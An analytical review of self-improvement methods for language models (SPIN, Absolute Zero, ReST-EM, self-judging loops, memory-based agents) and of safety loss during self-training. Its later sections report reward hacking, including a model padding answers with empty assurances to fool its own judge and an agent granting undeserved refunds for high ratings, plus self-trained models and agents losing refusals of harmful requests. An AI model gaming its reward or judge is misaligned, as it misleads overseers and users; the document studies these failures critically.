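A method needs no judge if it already has good answers to imitate. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) takes the prompts from an existing fine-tuning dataset and has the previous round's model answer them. It always prefers the dataset's human answer to the model's. In the method's main form, the loss is the DPO loss on these pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference.

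Chen and colleagues prove that training stops only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. At that point, no change to the model can favor either set of answers over the other on average. The human data therefore limits how good the model can become, as they acknowledge. SPIN would train a model away from its own answer even if that answer were better than the human one.

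The SPIN experiments started with a 7B model already trained on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from the same collection. Four rounds raised the model's average on a six-test leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average and the second 1.32, and later gains approached zero. More supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data added no more than about one point, so contrasting the model's answers with the target answers improved the model more than imitating the targets alone.

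The "human" answers in this experiment came from OpenAI's models, which had generated the UltraChat dialogues. The experiment shows that a model can move closer to a fixed target but does not test whether the method can bring a model to human level.

### From role-play to setting problems

The survey uses the term "self-play" mainly for conversations between copies of a model, although SPIN also has it in its name. In DITTO, a model plays characters and learns to stay in role. In SOTOPIA-π, each copy has a role and a social goal. The survey also lists a study of simulated debates, but that study examined the biases of such simulations and did not propose a way to improve models.

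The survey's most prominent example is AMIE, a medical dialogue system from DeepMind that was trained in a simulated environment. Tao and colleagues report that it surpassed primary care physicians in diagnostic accuracy. AMIE's developers mixed the simulated dialogues with supervised training data, so this result alone cannot show how much the self-play contributed. Tao and colleagues value self-play because it gives feedback without an environment, but a consultation between two copies of a model has no winner, so the feedback is only another model's assessment.

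In a later kind of self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model play both roles. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description. Python runs the programs to find the true outputs and check the solver's answers. A filter removes programs that crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

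The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. If $s$ is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed, the proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the reward for that task is 0.25 when six attempts succeed, 0.875 when one does, and 0 when none do. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favors moderate difficulty.

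The model was given only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Alibaba's 7B Qwen coding model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated examples, scored 48.6. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3B and 13.2 at 14B. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on curated problems.

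The method avoids outside data only in the reinforcement learning stage, since the Qwen model it starts from had already learned from human code and text. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it was trained only on code in this stage. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 37.0, so much of the gain may come from abilities the model already had from pretraining.

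Successors from 2026 change the tasks and the rewards. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies self-play to optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. The proposer writes a plain-language description, a mathematical formulation and code that calls a standard solver program. The solving role receives only the description and must reconstruct the formulation and the code. Both roles share one set of weights, so training the model to write valid problems also trains it to solve them.

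In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), the proposer and solver have separate weights, and the solver learns only from problems it solves at most half the time. *CompassPlay* (2026) bases the proposer's reward on how a task changes the solver, not just on its difficulty.

### How far the AlphaZero analogy goes

Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, and the comparison partly holds. Python serves as the referee for programs, as the Lean 4 proof checker in *CompassPlay* does for formal proofs. The proposer's reward also helps keep the tasks challenging, as AlphaZero's opponent did by growing stronger along with the player.

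AlphaZero learned Go by playing Go, whereas Absolute Zero trains on puzzles and depends on the skills carrying over to other tasks. Python can verify the answer to a puzzle but not whether the puzzle teaches anything useful. The optimization method has a similar limitation, because a solver program can find the best answer to a formula but cannot check whether the formula matches the description. AlphaZero also began with no human data, while these methods begin with a pretrained model.

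*SPADE* (2026) lists open-ended language and sparse rewards among the reasons self-play is harder for language models. It also describes Self-Questioning Language Models, a method in which the model invents problems from a topic and a majority vote among its answers, rather than an outside check, decides which are correct. The method can therefore reward a mistake that most of the answers share.

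### Keeping old skills

Training on new examples can damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Between the first and last self-rewarding models, accuracy fell from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broader knowledge test, barely changed.

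Tao and colleagues describe three families of remedies, including replay and regularization. Replay mixes old data with the new, as ReST does with its seed data. If the old data is unavailable, the model can generate substitutes, as in Self-Synthesized Rehearsal. Regularization penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier behavior or parameters. InstructGPT's training did this by comparing each token's probability with its probability under the initial model. DPO's reference model serves much the same function, so the losses in self-rewarding occurred despite such a safeguard. In SPIN the reference is always the previous round's model, which limits each step but not the total drift over many rounds.

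Architectural methods separate or merge parameters. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which developers can remove to recover the old model. Merging combines the weights of several models, such as a specialist and a generalist. Tao and colleagues still consider the balance between learning and retention unsolved, and doubt that conventional remedies are enough for a model that trains repeatedly.

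### Updating memory instead of weights

A system can also learn without changing the model's weights, by changing the text the model reads. Tao and colleagues distinguish external memory, a store the system searches when needed, from working memory, the notes and beliefs that guide the current task. In Reflexion, for example, an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and reads those notes before trying again.

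"A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models" describes three operations on external memory: insert, reflect and forget. Suppose the model from the invented round cannot be retrained but can keep notes. It inserts a record of each failed multiplication. After several failures, it reflects on them and adds a general rule to keep the columns aligned when a number has a zero in the middle. It can then forget the individual failures to save space. MemGPT discards its oldest messages first, while MemoryBank lets each item fade according to when it was stored.

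Developers can read and delete notes in external memory, which is much harder to do with what a model has learned in its weights. But a note helps only if the system retrieves it and the model can apply it, and a mistaken rule can mislead every later attempt. Of the eight external memory systems that the survey compares, only MemGPT and MemoryBank have a forgetting mechanism.

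## Why repeated rounds stall, and what they can do to alignment

According to Tao and colleagues, the methods of 2024 had trouble making further gains beyond the third round. One possible reason they mention is that the model's ability to criticize its own answers may not have grown along with its aims, though they say this needs more evidence. One of the two studies they cite for the stall, ReST-EM, uses no self-criticism.

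### ReST-EM

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied ReST-EM to Google's PaLM 2 models. For training, they used 7,500 competition-style problems from MATH and 2,342 programming exercises from APPS. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each math problem, or 64 to each programming problem.
2. An external check marks every solution right or wrong, using the known answer or a set of test cases.
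3. The method keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems do not dominate.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these solutions, and the resulting model writes the solutions for the next round.

The fine-tuning maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong solutions therefore have no effect, not even as examples to avoid. Singh and colleagues derive the procedure from expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. With exact updates, no round could lower a certain lower bound on the log-probability of success on the training problems. The theory promises nothing about new problems.

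In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily from round to round, but accuracy on new problems did not. On MATH, the larger model, PaLM 2-L, reached 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. A single round with three times as many samples, the same total as three rounds, reached 40.3%, which is 1.6 points lower. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only about a third as many training problems as MATH.

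The survey's hypothesis cannot explain this, because the answer key and the test cases were as reliable in the last round as in the first. Tao and colleagues may have misread ReST-EM, since their main table lists its feedback as coming from the model, although their text correctly describes a reward for correct answers. ReST-EM is also not good evidence for a limit of three rounds, because it was still improving on MATH in the third round and had already got worse on APPS in the second.

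### When the judge falls behind

The hypothesis does better where a model does the judging. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, trained a 7B Qwen model to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The model also wrote the questions and judged the answers. The question writer earned a reward for questions that split the judge's verdicts. If the judge approves a share $s$ of the attempts at a question, the reward is the entropy

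$$r_{\text{write}}=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s),$$

which is 1 when the judge approves half the attempts and 0 when it approves all or none.

This should favor questions at the edge of the model's ability. But an impossible question can earn just as much if the judge cannot assess the answers and approves about half of them at random. Without training for the judge, by the third cycle the question writer was producing extremely hard or unsolvable questions and collecting high rewards, and the solver had stopped improving. The method admitted a question only if the judge approved its reference answer often enough, but this check relied on the same weak judge, so it could not keep such questions out.

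Training the judge in every cycle reduced the reward hacking and let the solver improve for longer, but its gains still leveled off. Accuracy rose further when the judge's training in the third cycle included a small amount of human-labeled data, equal to 1% of a rival method's training set. Sun, Cheng and colleagues adapted Absolute Zero to the same search task, and it stopped improving from the third round.

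This is the best support for the survey's hypothesis, though it comes from one small model and one kind of task. The account of the judge's training is also unclear, because it describes the reference verdicts as the judge's own earlier scores in one place and as the results of rule-based checks in another. If the verdicts came from rules, the loop depended on an external check.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows that it is not enough for the judge to change along with the model. Qwen3-4B-Base solved grade-school problems from GSM8K, and the current version of the same model judged whether each answer was correct, with the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching training on true answers.

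With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to add empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. A panel of four judges, three of them frozen models from other developers, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the model found text patterns that most of the judges accepted.

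Showing the judge the true answer for some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the judge's prompts included true answers, and slipped only slightly when 1% did. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

The form of the reward may also explain why a few answer keys have such a large effect. In an invented example, a judge without the answer key gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for a wrong solution full of assurances and 90% for an honest, correct one. The wrong solution then leads by only about 0.1 in log-probability. If, with the key, the judge lowers the wrong solution's probability to 0.1%, the correct one leads by 6.8. Because the method compares solutions to the same problem without rescaling the differences, one problem with a key can outweigh many without.

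The two studies are easier to reconcile if we distinguish two meanings of "co-evolution". In the GSM8K experiment, the judge shared the model's changing weights but was not trained to judge better. In the search experiment, the judge was trained for its task, and the loop lasted longer. In both, a small amount of ground truth from outside the loop added something the loop could not produce itself.

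### A model of the leveling-off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a pair of equations. They start from the idea that a model can learn from itself as long as it is better at picking good answers than at writing them. Both abilities improve at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

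$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k\,(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

- $U_s$ is the model's average uncertainty about an answer it writes, measured by the negative log-probability.
- $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answer it picks from several of its own, after discarding those it scored poorly.
- $E$ is the drive to improve, which shrinks as the gap closes.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast each uncertainty falls, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$.
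- $k$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data.

The solution is an exponential curve that flattens out. With starting values $U_{s,0}$ and $U_{v,0}$, the solver ends at

$$U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(U_{s,0}-U_{v,0}-\frac{b}{k}\right).$$

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7, with $b=0$. If the verifier never improves ($\beta=0$), the solver stops at 0.7, the verifier's starting value. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 0.4, and the solver's total gain doubles. In this model, a verifier that fails to keep up does limit the loop, as the survey supposes, but the loop still stalls later when the verifier improves as in the second case.

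In ten epochs of self-training on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainties well, with $R^2$ above 0.9. This is weak evidence for the proposed cause, since such curves fit many processes that slow down. The equations also assume that the verifier improves more slowly than the solver, which is what most needs explaining. They model confidence rather than correctness, and both uncertainties can only fall while the gap drives training. The equations therefore cannot describe a model that grows more confident while its accuracy collapses, as in the GSM8K experiment.

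Sun, Liang and colleagues also replaced some of the self-chosen answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over three schedules (adding these answers early, late or evenly), accuracy on MATH rose by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. The choice of schedule changed the result by at most 2.2 points. DeepSeek-V3's answers seem to help mainly where it is clearly better than the model being trained.

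### Model collapse

The survey raises a separate danger, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose quality and diversity. Copying errors alone can cause it, even without a judge or a reward. Suppose a model uses an unusual but valid method in 1% of its answers, and its successor trains only on 100 randomly chosen answers from that model. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 uses the method, in which case the successor may never learn it. Each further generation can lose more rare material in the same way.

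This argument assumes that generated data replaces the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models degraded when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it accumulated alongside the real data. The paper also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates, however many generations follow. The survey by Tao et al. cites theoretical work on balancing real and synthetic data, so it does not present collapse as inevitable.

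Filtering also helps because an external check adds information that the model did not generate. In ReST-EM, the trained PaLM 2-L was more likely than the original to solve a problem at least once, however many attempts it had. Collapse would have the opposite effect, so this suggests that the method avoids it, at least over a few rounds. ReST-EM also starts each fine-tuning from the original model, so copying errors do not build up in the weights. But filters can also remove diversity. For example, a filter that keeps only the most common answer discards rare correct answers along with the mistakes.

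### Safety before and after self-training

A loop can keep improving at its task while getting worse in ways nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls this "misevolution" and tests four Qwen models before and after Absolute Zero training. The table gives the share of responses that counted as safe on three sets of harmful requests, and the share of malicious-code requests that the model refused.

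| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not reported |
| Base 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not reported |
| Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

Some of the changes are small. The 7B base model's 4.5-point drop on HarmBench, for example, is 18 of 400 requests. But safety fell in all 14 comparisons, and it declined gradually when the researchers tracked two 7B models over 200 training steps. The programming puzzles that the models set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful.

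SEAgent, a computer-use agent, also became less safe after training on tasks adapted to its failures. The share of risky test tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For example, it had refused a request to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but began carrying it out after training.

The experiments do not show that self-generated data caused the decline. Shao and colleagues report no comparison between the Qwen models and ones trained for as long, by the same method, on problems written by people, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. The two base models are also a poor test of lost alignment, since they had only been pretrained and gave unsafe responses to over a third of the HarmBench requests from the start.

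*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tests instruction-tuned models that initially refused almost every harmful request. After 500 steps of EVOL-RL, a method that trains a model's reasoning without labeled answers, refusals fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero training had a similar effect. The study did not include a comparison with training on human-written problems, so it shows that these loops erode refusals, but not that they do so more than other training.

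### Unsafe lessons in memory

A model can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and its rate of producing working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

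In a simulated customer service job, an agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to offer refunds that did not serve the company. This is reward hacking through memory, since the agent's notes link an action to a good score but do not record whether the action was right. Similar failures occurred in other jobs, but in most of those tests the researchers had written the misleading memories themselves. Those tests show that a model will follow a bad pattern in its notes, but they are weaker evidence of how often an agent would write such notes unaided.

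*SEABench* (2026) compares agents that evolve without changing their weights to agents that do not evolve. Evolution raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, but it also raised safety failures from 24% to 32% of attempts (from 833 to 1,105, with 3,435 attempts in each group). The benchmark searches for situations in which evolution leads to failures, and its developers warn that these cases may not be representative. The figures are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

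### Attempts to preserve safety

After self-training, a short round of safety training raised the 7B base model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its initial 64.0%. Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat memories as references, not rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss instead of repairing it. They identified the internal features that contribute most to refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalized training for changing them:

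$$\text{objective}=\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\text{change in the safety features}.$$

With the penalty, the refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models gained as much ability as without it. A safety reward model, which scores the outputs instead, preserved less safety and reduced the gains. The penalty resembles the regularization that the survey recommends for preventing forgetting, applied to a small part of the network.

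The result calls for some caution. Liu and colleagues give $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main result probably used 0.8, because they report refusals of only about 90% at 0.5. At 0.8, the model could refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. Switching the chosen features off entirely lowered a Llama model's refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, so about half of its refusals did not depend on them. Refusing harmful requests is also only one part of alignment, so a model could pass this test and still deceive its judge, as the GSM8K model did.

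### The survey's own treatment of alignment

Tao and colleagues discuss safety in one paragraph at the end of their list of open problems. They write that models must align with human values, mention bias in simulated political debates, and cite OpenAI's Superalignment program as an initial attempt at a self-evolving model aligned with human ethics. The program had the somewhat different aim of building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then using it to help align much more capable systems.

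OpenAI announced its Superalignment program in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike said safety had lost out to new products. OpenAI said it would spread the work across its other research groups. The survey's revision of 3 June still bases its argument for alignment on the program.

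The introduction has a similar problem. It presents WizardLM-2, a Microsoft model, as a success of self-evolution that outperformed the first version of GPT-4. Microsoft's researchers had released the model in mid-April 2024, about a week before the survey first appeared, and withdrawn it almost at once. They said they had missed a toxicity test required before release. The survey's example of success had therefore not completed its developer's safety checks, although this does not show that the model was toxic.

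The survey's more useful material on alignment is in its chapter on updating, which covers two relevant methods. Elastic Reset counters drift by periodically returning a model to an average of its earlier states, and WARM averages several reward models to make reward hacking harder. Tao and colleagues discuss both as ways to keep old skills, and do not connect them to the risk that repeated training for accuracy may weaken a model's safety training.
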